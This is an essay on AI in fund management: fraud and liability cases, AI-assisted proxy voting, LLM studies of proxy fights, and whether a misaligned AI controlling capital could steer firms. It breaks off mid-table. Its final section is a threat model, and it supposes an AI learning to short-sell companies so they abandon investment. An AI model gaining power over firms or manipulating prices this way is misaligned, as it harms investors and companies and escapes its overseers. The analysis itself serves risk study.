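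Two lawsuits from October 2026 concern alleged frauds in which there was no real adviser. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) covers the first, in which the SEC says two shell companies impersonated staff of well-known firms and used invented AI signals to take $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) covers the second, an alleged scheme that raised over $130 million with forged SEC certificates and a sham AI trading platform. The scheme promised returns of 60% a month, which would turn $1,000 into about $281,000 in a year.

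More such cases seem likely. The SEC created a post for AI and examinations in July 2026, and Nicodemus (*By creating a new AI and exams position, SEC may be ramping*, 2026) thinks this may mean stricter enforcement of its advertising rules. But while a regulator can disprove a firm's claim that it uses machine learning by looking at its computers, it is much harder to check a claim that the firm tested its machine learning properly.

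### Tyndaris and the $20 million day

An English court almost had to rule on a dispute over an investment account run by AI. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run the account for MMWWVWM (VWM) using a system known as K1. *AI-powered investments* (Simmons & Simmons, 2019) describes the dispute from both sides' court filings. K1 was supposed to predict market sentiment from live news and social media, and VWM wanted no human intervention, to keep emotion and bias out of the trading.

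Trading began in December 2017, and the notional amount peaked at $2.5 billion. VWM lost about $22 million, $20 million of it on 14 February 2018, and demanded that trading stop. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

The size of the loss proves little, because if the notional amount was at its peak that day, $20 million was only 0.8% of it, and a portfolio of shares often falls that much. The court would have had to examine how Tyndaris had tested K1, what it had told VWM, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The last question was awkward for VWM, which had asked for no human intervention. But the two sides settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so the court never ruled on these questions.

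Simmons & Simmons expected that defendants might one day argue that they did not cause a loss because an AI system's independent decision broke the chain of causation, but doubted that this would persuade a court. A Canadian tribunal has since rejected a similar argument. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this remarkable and ordered the airline to pay compensation, Collyer Bristow reports.

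### Whose knowledge counts

Sometimes a court has to decide what a trader knew, which is difficult when a program made the trade. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off its supply of outside prices. A trading program run by the firm B2C2 then used an extreme price that its programmer had set for such gaps. It sold ether worth about 12 bitcoin for roughly 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

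Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. The trial judge looked at what B2C2's programmer had in mind when he wrote the code. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2020 that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, but it considered the whole period from the programming to the trade, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had tried to take advantage of that. It decided he hadn't, so the defence of mistake failed.

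Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If an agent instead learned by trial and error to quote absurd prices whenever an exchange had an outage, nobody would have had those prices in mind when writing the code. But an owner who saw the behaviour in the logs and left the agent running would have known about it before the next trade, so the Court of Appeal's longer period makes the test easier to apply to systems that learn. If nobody read the logs, a court would have to decide whether somebody should have read them.

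### Testing, proof and the model's supplier

None of these cases settled how much testing is enough. Simmons & Simmons recommends tests that resemble live trading as closely as possible, and thinks machine learning may need more testing than other trading software. But no amount of testing finds every fault. If a fault shows up on one trading day in 500 on average, a year of testing has about a 39% chance of revealing it. Raising the chance to 95% would take about six years, by which time the firm would probably have replaced the model.

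EU trading firms must test trading algorithms before using them and be able to cancel all their orders at once. These rules are mainly meant to prevent disorderly markets, so a model could pass every required test and still make bad investments.

A client who shows that the manager was careless must usually also show that the carelessness caused the loss. Suppose a manager skipped an important test and its AI agent then lost $10 million on one trade. Experts fix the fault that the test would have caught and run the agent 100 times from the same starting point. If the repaired agent makes the losing trade in 45 runs, the fault probably caused the loss and the client can recover the $10 million. If it makes the trade in 55 runs, the loss would probably have happened anyway and the client gets nothing.

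English courts sometimes use a less strict test, under which it can be enough that the defendant's conduct "materially contributed to the damage". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't apply this test to AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*. That would help clients in cases like the second one, if they can get access to the agent and its records.

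The company that supplied the model may also be liable. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without people. But it also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. A company that sells a system built to trade on its own is therefore more likely to be liable than one whose chatbot a fund has connected to a broker.

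Contracts will probably settle most of this in practice, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects the same. If a client loses $20 million through a manager's breach, and the manager's contract with its supplier caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees of $200,000, the manager bears the other $19.8 million. If the manager can't pay, the client may struggle to recover the money from the supplier, because the two have no contract and English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss caused by negligence between strangers.

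### The rules in late 2026

The United States has no rule specifically about AI in investment advice. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the SEC proposed one in July 2023 to stop firms from using predictive technology to steer investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investor's expense. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise such conflicts, whereas under the existing duty they can often disclose them and get consent. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and would have to issue a new one to pursue such a rule, according to its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). It also withdrew a proposal on advisers' outsourcing that day, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025). That proposal would have required advisers to vet and monitor important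 suppliers, possibly including suppliers of AI models.

In the EU, ESMA stated in May 2024 that a firm's board remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement concerned services for retail investors and explained how existing law applies to AI.

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the English approach with two newer EU laws, the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. Neither law does much for investors who lose money. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice or portfolio management. A bank that uses a model to refuse a small loan therefore faces stricter requirements under the Act than a fund that uses a similar model to invest billions. The directive makes producers liable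 for defective software even if they weren't careless, but it covers injury and damage to property or data, not purely financial losses.

Britain relies partly on holding individuals responsible. Its senior-manager rules require firms to record what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives at least one person a strong reason to ask how a model works. But the FCA must prove the steps were inadequate, and a fine doesn't compensate the client. Policymakers are examining how the existing framework will work as AI systems take more decisions themselves, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

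### Whether autonomous systems need new liability rules

The taskforce published its final statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce found that English law can already resolve most disputes about AI without special legislation. The statement isn't binding, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

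The best argument for this view is that existing duties don't depend on the technology. A manager who took a client's money owes the same care whether an analyst, a regression or an AI agent picks the shares. A special law would have to define AI, and firms could dispute the definition. The taskforce defines it as "technology that is autonomous", according to the Law Gazette. Read literally, that definition could include the simple rule behind an index fund and exclude a neural network that only advises a portfolio manager.

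Existing law can also adapt as normal practice changes. The Law Gazette reports the taskforce's view that a lawyer could be liable for *failing* to use AI when a reasonably careful professional would have used it. If courts applied the same reasoning to fund managers, insisting on human judgement could expose them to liability.

One argument for new rules is that the existing ones mostly depend on fault. If a manager tested an agent sensibly and it still did something disastrous, the client may have no claim. Even if the manager was careless, the evidence is in the manager's own records and may be hard for anyone to interpret. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

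Making managers liable for every loss would go too far, because they would have to insure investors against losses that happen even when nobody has done anything wrong. A fund with an expected return of 4% a year and volatility of 20% loses money in about 42% of years, even if its model works perfectly.

The case for a narrower rule about evidence is stronger. The law could require firms to record which version of a model made each trade, what information it used and who had changed it. If a firm couldn't produce the records, the court would presume that its carelessness had caused the loss. The cost would fall most heavily on small firms, and some clients with weak claims would win. But without good records, a firm can save money by checking less.

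Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by dropping human review, and this adds 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of an error that costs clients $50 million. The clients' expected loss rises by $5 million a year. If they could prove their case only one time in ten, the firm's expected liability would rise by $500,000 a year, so the firm would still profit from dropping the review. If better records let them prove it three times in ten, the expected liability would rise by $1.5 million a year, and keeping the review would be cheaper.

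## Shareholder votes prepared or cast by machines

A manager's duties of care and loyalty also apply when it votes a client's shares, according to the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, published in December 2026. But a large manager may have to vote on 100,000 items a year. Many managers have relied on two outside firms for help, and a few have started to use AI instead.

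### From the company to the vote

A ballot item, such as a vote on the chief executive's pay, usually goes through these steps:

1. The company's board puts the item on the ballot for the annual meeting. Shareholders can also submit proposals, for example asking the company to appoint an independent chair.
2. The company publishes a proxy statement with the items and the board's arguments. For a shareholder's proposal, it normally includes the sponsor's arguments too.
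3. A proxy adviser compares each item with its voting guidelines and sends its clients a recommendation.
4. The fund manager decides how to vote. Some managers use the proxy adviser's recommendation as the default, so that it becomes their vote unless someone changes it.
5. The manager sends voting instructions through an electronic platform, and the company counts the votes.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) shows how much work the fourth step can involve. In 2025 the firm voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings. Its stewardship team had 31 people at the end of the year, which comes to about 3,200 proposals per person, or about half an hour for each proposal if they did nothing else all year. Portfolio managers and analysts help, but a smaller firm may have no stewardship specialists.

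Regulators also encouraged managers to use proxy advisers. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, recounted this history in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. In 1988 the Labor Department stated that voting a pension plan's shares is a fiduciary act. The SEC adopted a voting rule in 2003, and its staff later indicated that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by handing votes to a proxy adviser. Managers came to believe that they had to vote on everything and that following an adviser was the safe way to do it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog has the full text under the title *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*.

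Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis together had about 97% of the proxy advice market by 2024, according to Banking Dive.

### Robovoting

In evidence to Congress, the law professor Paul Rose accused investors of robovoting, which he described as "mechanically following proxy advisers' recommendations without independent analysis", according to Board Agenda's *JPMorgan ditches proxy advisers in the US* (2026).

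Robovoting clearly exists, but there is no reliable figure for how common it is. Iliev and Lowry (2026) found in *Optional shareholder voting* that mutual funds, which have to vote, tend to follow ISS's recommendations. Other institutional managers can choose whether to vote. Small ones often don't vote or side with management, while large ones use their votes to monitor companies more closely. Requiring all managers to vote may therefore encourage robovoting among those that would otherwise not vote.

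Daly wrote in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) that many quant managers consider most votes irrelevant to their strategies but still vote, often using a proxy adviser's default settings. Such a manager may buy the shares a model selects and vote them according to the adviser's guidelines, without anyone at the firm deciding which shares to buy or how to vote.

Robovoting is hard to measure because most ballot items are routine. Suppose ISS agrees with management on 90 of 100 items. A manager who always backs management will agree with ISS 90% of the time without reading its reports. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, class a fund as actively voting if it departs from ISS on more than 5% of votes, so this manager would count as active. Only the ten disputed items can distinguish following ISS from following management, and even on those a manager may agree with ISS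 for its own reasons.

### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026, J.P. Morgan's asset management business told clients that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies. It would use an AI tool called Proxy IQ to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, about 30% of the meetings at which the firm voted in 2025.

J.P. Morgan's staff stopped seeing proxy advisers' recommendations starting with the 2025 voting season. On 1 April 2026 the firm also stopped using the advisers' research and data in the United States, except where it has a conflict of interest or a rule requires it to delegate the vote.

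Proxy IQ covers only the American shares that the firm's asset management business holds, including those in mixed funds. *Letter to Shareholders* (Erdoes, 2026) links the system to more than $7 trillion in client assets, which can mislead because that figure includes bonds, cash and money the firm doesn't manage. The asset management business had $4.3 trillion at the end of 2025, of which $1.28 trillion was classed as equities, including non-American shares.

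Accounts also differ on how much the AI does. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers. J.P. Morgan's own report describes a more limited role, in which AI helps to assess filings, collect data and summarise research. In both accounts, people decide how to vote, and nobody has reported that Proxy IQ votes on its own.

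Portfolio managers can also disagree with each other. When Goldman Sachs gave its two top executives $80 million each in shares to keep them at the bank, some of J.P. Morgan's managers voted for the pay package and others voted against it. J.P. Morgan split its vote on 2,198 proposals in 2025, about 2% of the total. Its staff met Tesla four times before voting for Elon Musk's pay plan, which was worth up to $1 trillion.

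These were unusually prominent votes, and all took place before the full switch to Proxy IQ. Staff can't spend that long on every director of 3,000 companies. J.P. Morgan's voting statistics don't show how often staff reject the AI's suggestions.

### Wells Fargo and Glass Lewis

Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management business soon followed with its own voting service and dropped ISS. According to Romanek's *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors*, the bank manages $2.5 trillion in client assets, but the change doesn't apply to the Wells Fargo mutual funds. Another firm, Allspring, manages those funds and votes their shares. The financial technology company Broadridge supplies the new service's data, research and means of casting votes. Teneo's *Staying Alive* (2026) calls the system AI-enabled, but the bank's announcement stressed independence from outside advisers.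 No other large manager seems to have publicly made the same switch by early December 2026.

Wells Fargo now makes its voting decisions in-house but still relies on an outside company for much of the information behind them. That supplier can influence a vote without recommending anything, by choosing which facts appear in a summary. NBIM's risk screen has a similar influence because it determines which companies NBIM's analysts consider.

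Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a standard set of recommendations by 2027 and give clients more tailored advice, according to Whalesbook's *JPMorgan Ditches Proxy Advisors, Bets Big on AI for Shareholder Votes*. In September 2026 it announced a merger with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*). Managers who want AI to help them vote may therefore end up buying it from a proxy adviser.

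### Is there a duty to vote?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that accused ISS and Glass Lewis of using their market share to promote political agendas. It told the SEC to consider four things:

- whether proxy advisers should register as investment advisers;
- whether they should disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest;
- whether managers who follow the same proxy adviser could count as a group, which can have to disclose its combined stake in a company;
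- whether following a proxy adviser on non-financial matters, such as diversity, breaches a manager's fiduciary duty.

The order also asked the Labor Department to strengthen the standards for pension plans and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate unfair competition, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge ISS's business. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the withdrawal was not a finding that ISS had broken the law.

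In a speech a few weeks after the order, Daly argued that because voting is a fiduciary act, a manager should consider whether to vote at all. A fund that exists only to match an index might reasonably stay out of disputes about how companies are run. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a proxy adviser, but asked whether clients benefit if a manager's votes are nearly identical to the adviser's. He also recommended AI agents, as long as people review the output, and said they could assess hundreds of proxy statements against a manager's stated values "pretty much, for free".

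A few months later, Daly complained that managers were still in "business-as-usual" mode (Debevoise, *Director Daly's Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities*, 2026). The SEC's December guidance included much of his argument. With the client's informed consent, a manager can agree not to vote, or to vote only on matters such as mergers. It can also let fund investors choose a voting policy (pass-through voting), or it can vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders (mirror voting) (Almazora, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, 2026).

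Mirror voting gives the other shareholders more influence. Suppose index funds hold 20% of a company and investors who automatically follow ISS hold 16%. If the index funds vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders, the remaining 80% of the shares decide the result, and ISS's followers hold a fifth of those. Mirror voting could therefore increase the power of proxy advisers even when it is meant to reduce it.

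Savers don't seem keen on mirror voting. In Vanguard's programme, which had $151 billion in participating assets in July 2026, it accounted for 1% of selections by value, compared with 38% for a policy of siding with the company's board.

### Did ISS lose influence in 2026?

Teneo, which advises companies, measured the gap in average support between items that ISS favoured and items that ISS opposed at S&P 500 meetings in the first half of each year.

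| Type of item | Gap in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 33 points | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| Directors in uncontested elections | 18.1 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Shareholder proposals on governance | 22 | 39 | 35 | 23 |
| Shareholder proposals on social issues | 20 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Shareholder proposals on the environment | 20 | 17 | – | 30 |

Teneo concludes that ISS's influence has not waned, because several gaps grew in 2026. But the gaps for pay and director elections, which appear on almost every company's ballot, are well below their 2023 levels. The jump for environmental proposals means little, since ISS supported only two of them in 2026.

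The gap in average support between proposals ISS backs and those it opposes can't show how many votes ISS changed, because ISS and investors react to the same facts. For example, suppose 100 companies hold votes on pay and no investor reads ISS's reports. Ninety ordinary pay plans get 95% support, five poor ones get 80% and five terrible ones get 60%. If ISS opposes the ten worst, the gap is 25 points. If support stays the same the next year but ISS opposes only the five terrible plans, the gap grows to 34 points, although ISS has influenced nobody.

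Teneo's results from 2025 to 2026 look a lot like this. The gap grew on pay and social issues, where ISS objected to management's position less often, and shrank on governance proposals and directors, where it objected more often. The growth in some gaps is therefore only weak evidence that ISS kept its influence.

The decline since 2023 is harder to explain this way. ISS opposed 9.6% of pay plans in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. If ISS was picking out worse plans, the gap should have widened, but it narrowed by five points. This is some evidence that ISS lost influence, though the pay plans may also have changed. AI voting tools can't have caused most of the decline, because most of it had already happened by 2024.

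Proxy IQ's effect would be hard to see in these averages anyway. If a manager with 2% of a company's shares had always followed ISS and then started ignoring it, the gap would shrink by about two points. J.P. Morgan says it already voted by its own guidelines, so its switch probably had a smaller effect.

Average support for shareholder proposals is also a poor measure. It rose to 27.9% in 2026 (Randall 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*), but the number of proposals submitted fell from 951 to 789. If the proposals that disappeared were mostly unpopular, the average would rise without any investor changing their mind.

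### How language models decide proxy fights

In a proxy fight, an activist investor usually asks shareholders to elect its own candidates to the board. Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026), in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, asked four AI systems how to vote in 49 contests from 2023 to 2025. All three work for Kekst CNC, a communications firm that advises companies in such fights. They gave each system the same prompt on three different days and told it to use only information from before the vote.

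| System | Backed the activist | Split its support | Backed management |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| Claude | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| Perplexity | 52% | 7% | 41% |

Management won 59% of the real contests, and ISS has backed management in about 56% of recent proxy fights. All four systems therefore sided with activists more often than either ISS or the voters did. Nobody knows which side would have run each company better, so this difference doesn't show that the systems were wrong. Some answers referred to the real result, so the systems did not always ignore later information. Knowing the result would tend to pull their answers towards the actual outcomes, so without it they might have favoured activists even more.

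The same system also changed its recommendation at least once in 38% of the contests. A manager could run each question several times and send any item with mixed answers to a person. That would catch random variation, but not a bias that appears in every run.

A small manager that replaces its ISS subscription with a chatbot may still get ISS's opinion second-hand. Support from ISS or Glass Lewis appeared as a reason in 71% of the systems' recommendations for management, more often than any other reason, and in 58% of those for activists.

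The systems also relied heavily on material written by the two sides. Press releases, including automated reprints, made up almost a third of the sources they cited, compared with 10% for regulatory filings and 6% for leading business media. Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies and activists should publish more press releases to "flood the zone". If that works, the side with the larger publicity budget could win votes without the better argument. A manager can reduce this risk by giving the model only the filings and in-house research.

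A proposal's wording can also affect what a voting agent recommends. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a home-made agent recommended a test proposal that its maker thought it should have rejected.

### Academic tests

Lee and Souther used a version of Meta's Llama model to apply ISS's published guidelines to shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. The model matched ISS's recommendation 71.7% of the time when it was given only the two sides' arguments, and 75% when it was also given the guidelines. Agreement was lowest where the guidelines call for a case-by-case decision. Such guidelines made up almost 45% of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals in 2021, up from less than 15% in earlier years.

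A mismatch could be the model's mistake or ISS's. Lee and Souther found that ISS was more likely to depart from the model's interpretation of the guidelines in management's favor when the company had hired a governance consultant. This may mean companies can influence ISS, though companies that hire consultants may differ in other ways. The model is fairly old, and a newer one might follow the guidelines more closely.

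In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) trained conventional machine-learning models to predict how a company's share price would move over three days if a proposal passed and if it failed. The system recommends whichever outcome has the higher predicted return.

They tested it on close votes from 2020 to 2024, because the market has usually priced in the result when a vote is one-sided. When the outcome matched the system's recommendation, returns were about one percentage point higher, or about $100 million for a $10 billion company. Following ISS or Glass Lewis brought no clear gain.

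Shareholders made the system's preferred choice in 53% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and ISS's recommendations matched it in only 28%. But a three-day price move is a narrow measure of a good vote, and some clients care about other things. ISS no longer sells its recommendations to academics, so Bakker and colleagues also had to use estimates based on how funds voted.

### Two proxy advisers or a few AI models

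In-house AI could spread out the power that two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, now hold. If fifty managers each wrote their own policy and had a model apply it, a company could no longer win most of them over by persuading ISS. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI representatives that would vote on behalf of individual investors. Shareholder votes can remove directors, so this would give ordinary savers some of the power their fund managers now hold.

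*Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) argues that J.P. Morgan may instead become a new gatekeeper. This concern seems exaggerated while Proxy IQ serves only J.P. Morgan, which already controlled those votes, but it would be more serious if the bank sold the system to other managers.

Estin and colleagues argue that concentration is more likely to return through managers' reliance on the same models. Most small and midsize managers can't afford to build their own system and may use ordinary chatbots, while the large managers' systems will probably run on the same few models. Suppose ten managers each own 4% of a company and are equally likely to vote either way on a disputed merger. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten vote the same way is about 0.2%. If they all follow the same model, they vote as a block with 40% of the shares.

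Managers who use the same model can still vote differently, because they can give it different policies and information. The Kekst results also show that one model can give different answers to the same question. But Edwards's 100 investor characters chose much the same shares despite their different philosophies, so a separate policy for each manager may produce less variety than one would hope.

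A block that forms this way would also be harder to detect. ISS publishes its guidelines, so a company can read the policy that many of its shareholders may be following. But when ten managers use private systems, the company and the managers themselves may not know that all ten rent the same model.

Concentration seems the greater risk for small managers, who have the least time to write a detailed policy or check the answers. Large managers with their own research are more likely to add independent views.

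### What voting data would settle it

Public voting records show how funds voted, but not why. To measure the influence of proxy advisers and AI, researchers would need to know for each disputed item:

- what ISS and Glass Lewis recommended, and when;
- what the manager's AI recommended, and which model and policy it used;
- whether the AI had seen a proxy adviser's opinion;
- whether a person changed the recommendation before the vote.

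J.P. Morgan stopped using proxy advisers' research only in the United States, so its votes abroad are a useful comparison. Suppose that before the switch it sided with ISS on half of disputed items both in the United States and abroad. If that share then fell to 35% in the United States and 45% abroad, the switch would account for roughly ten points of the 15-point American decline. The estimate would be less reliable if the kinds of items on the ballot had also changed.

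Researchers could test for a new concentration by comparing pairs of managers with similar policies. If pairs that use the same model agree on 80% of disputed items and pairs that use different models agree on 60%, the shared model is probably making their votes more alike. The comparison would be stronger if it followed managers who switched models, since managers who think alike may also choose the same supplier.

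Managers could test ISS's influence more directly, without waiting for another voting season. They could give their model 500 old ballot items twice, once with ISS's recommendation and once without it, and count how many answers changed. They would also need to repeat the run without the recommendation, because some answers would change by chance. If 20% changed when the recommendation was added and 8% changed on the repeat, ISS would still be influencing a manager that no longer paid for its advice.

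## Whether control of capital would give a misaligned AI power over firms

A fund manager invests other people's money and votes their shares. If an AI system ran a $10 billion fund and the clients disliked how it treated a company, they could withdraw their money, and the system would lose its influence over that company. An owner investing their own money can ignore such complaints for decades. Software can't own shares in its own name, so a misaligned AI would need a person or a company to hold them for it.

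A management firm does get to keep the fees it earns. At a fee of 1%, the $10 billion fund earns its management firm $100 million a year. If an AI controlled the firm and saved all of that income, it would take a century to accumulate $10 billion, ignoring costs and investment gains. Some clients also can't leave quickly. An ETF's shareholders can sell within seconds, but investors in a venture fund may have to wait ten years.

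Investors can influence a company by selling its shares or threatening to, which economists call "exit", or by voting their shares or arguing with management, which they call "voice". Some investors also have direct control, through a majority of the shares, seats on the board or the terms of a loan.

### What a share price can make a company do

When one investor sells Exxon shares to another, Exxon receives nothing. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews why the share price can still change what a company does.

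Executives learn from their company's share price. If the shares fall by 8% after the company announces that it will buy a rival, the board may conclude that investors have noticed a problem and call off the deal. One study that Bond and colleagues cite found that companies were much more likely to cancel after a bad reaction, at least where the deal was easy to reverse and investors plausibly knew something the executives didn't. Executives also care about the price because their pay often depends on it.

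A low share price makes raising new money more expensive too. A company that needs $1 billion has to issue 10 million shares at $100 each, but 12.5 million at $80. A low price also attracts buyers for the whole company. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) found that a fall in valuation from the 75th percentile to the 25th raises the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6%.

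A trader could exploit managers who treat share prices as information. In a model that Bond and colleagues describe, a short seller who knows nothing about a company pushes its share price down. The manager takes the fall as bad news and cancels a good investment, which makes the company worth less, so the short seller profits. A buyer who pushes the price up loses money, because the higher price encourages the company to invest too much, which also lowers its value. An AI that pursued only high returns could therefore learn to short companies in ways that discourage them from investing. An AI that tried to make a company expand by pushing its price up would have to accept losses and explain them to its clients.

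It is less clear how often prices change executives' minds. An older study found that share prices added little to predictions of companies' investment once cash flow and sales were known, and concluded that the market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues respond by comparing prices to a pilot's instruments, which may rarely show anything the pilot can't see through the window but matter a great deal when they prevent a crash.

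More recent evidence suggests that executives do respond to investors' tastes, within limits. Li, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *Green Price Pressure*, estimated how much each company's share price would rise if its environmental record improved, given who owned its shares. Companies with more to gain improved more over the next three years, but mainly when their chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price. The response was clearest on waste and the use of natural resources, and there was little on climate change. Investors seem to have got the changes that were fairly easy to make.

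### Why divestment does little when flows move markets so much

If prices matter, an AI might punish a company by selling its shares. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) calculates the effect when ethical investors do this. Its formula uses the share of money that ethical investors control (less than 2% of American stock market wealth), the share of companies they avoid (about a quarter), and how closely those companies' returns follow the rest of the market (very closely). Because a large portfolio of the avoided shares has such similar returns to a large portfolio of the others, other investors will hold a few more of the avoided shares in exchange for a tiny extra return.

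The result is a rise of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, in the targeted companies' cost of capital. A project that had to return 8% a year would have to return 8.0044%. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that even a much higher estimate of how much ethical money there is gives a rise of only 8 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

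Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, seem to find the opposite. They estimate that when an investor sells $1 of bonds and buys $1 of shares, the total value of the American stock market rises by about $5. Koijen (2022), in *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets*, says that in standard models a sovereign wealth fund could buy 10% of that market and raise prices by less than 1%. If each $1 invested added $5 to the market's value, the same purchase would raise prices by about 50%.

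Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, repeated the estimate with a different method and data through 2025. Using twelve groups of investors, they estimated a multiplier of about 4.5, but a statistical test rejected the assumption that all twelve respond to prices in the same way. With only the six largest groups, which hold more than 97% of the shares, the test did not reject the assumption, and the multiplier rose to 9.4. The exact multiplier is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are far above the 0.05 to 0.1 that standard models imply.

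Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the investor is trading. An investor who sells Ford shares can usually find someone willing to hold more Ford and less General Motors. Finding someone willing to hold more shares and fewer bonds is much harder, because many funds' mandates fix how much they keep in each. Divestment swaps one company's shares for another's, so the smaller multipliers apply.

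| What the investor buys | What they sell | Rise in value per dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stock market | Bonds | $3 to $8 | Gabaix and Koijen |
| The whole stock market | Bonds | $4.5 or $9.4 | Hahn and colleagues |
| Sustainable funds | The market as a whole | $0.4 or $0.7 (for green shares) | van der Beck |
| One company's shares | Varies | $0.3 to $1.2 | Earlier studies cited by Hahn and colleagues |

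The two figures for sustainable funds come from successive versions of the same paper, *Flow-Driven ESG Returns* (van der Beck, 2022) and van der Beck (2023). Both figures are still much higher than Berk and van Binsbergen's model suggests, so some disagreement remains about how willing investors are to swap one share for another.

A small fall in share price matters less to companies than to traders. If a company pays its shareholders 2% of its value a year and the payments grow steadily, a lasting 1% fall in its share price raises its cost of capital by only about two basis points. That probably wouldn't affect an executive's decision about whether to build a factory.

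An AI that wanted to steer a particular company would get little help from the large multiplier. In a market of 500 companies worth $100 billion each, moving $10 billion from bonds into all of them equally would add about $50 billion to their combined value, but each company would gain only 0.1%. Putting the whole $10 billion into one company might raise its price by around 10%. The effect may be larger at companies whose shares rarely trade. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, predicts that the multiplier for a single company is higher when its share price is volatile and when investors trade a smaller fraction of its value each day.

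### How Engine No. 1 won three seats at Exxon

Voice can require much less money than exit. In December 2020, Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about $250 million, announced that it would try to replace four of Exxon's twelve directors. The firm owned 0.02% of Exxon's shares. It won three seats at the annual meeting in May 2021.

The ExxonMobil campaign's success depended on persuading much larger shareholders. Van Wert (2021), in *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*, reports that Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, held more than a hundred meetings with institutional investors. BlackRock and Vanguard had supported less than 5% of environmental, social and governance proposals between 2015 and 2019, so Penner talked a lot about Exxon's finances. The company's market value had halved in ten years, its debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion, and none of its independent directors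 had worked in the oil and gas industry.

The votes show how much the three largest index managers mattered. The table combines figures from Van Wert with the voting records in Ball, Miller and Westcott (2021), in *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*

| Engine No. 1's candidate | Index managers in favour | Votes | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
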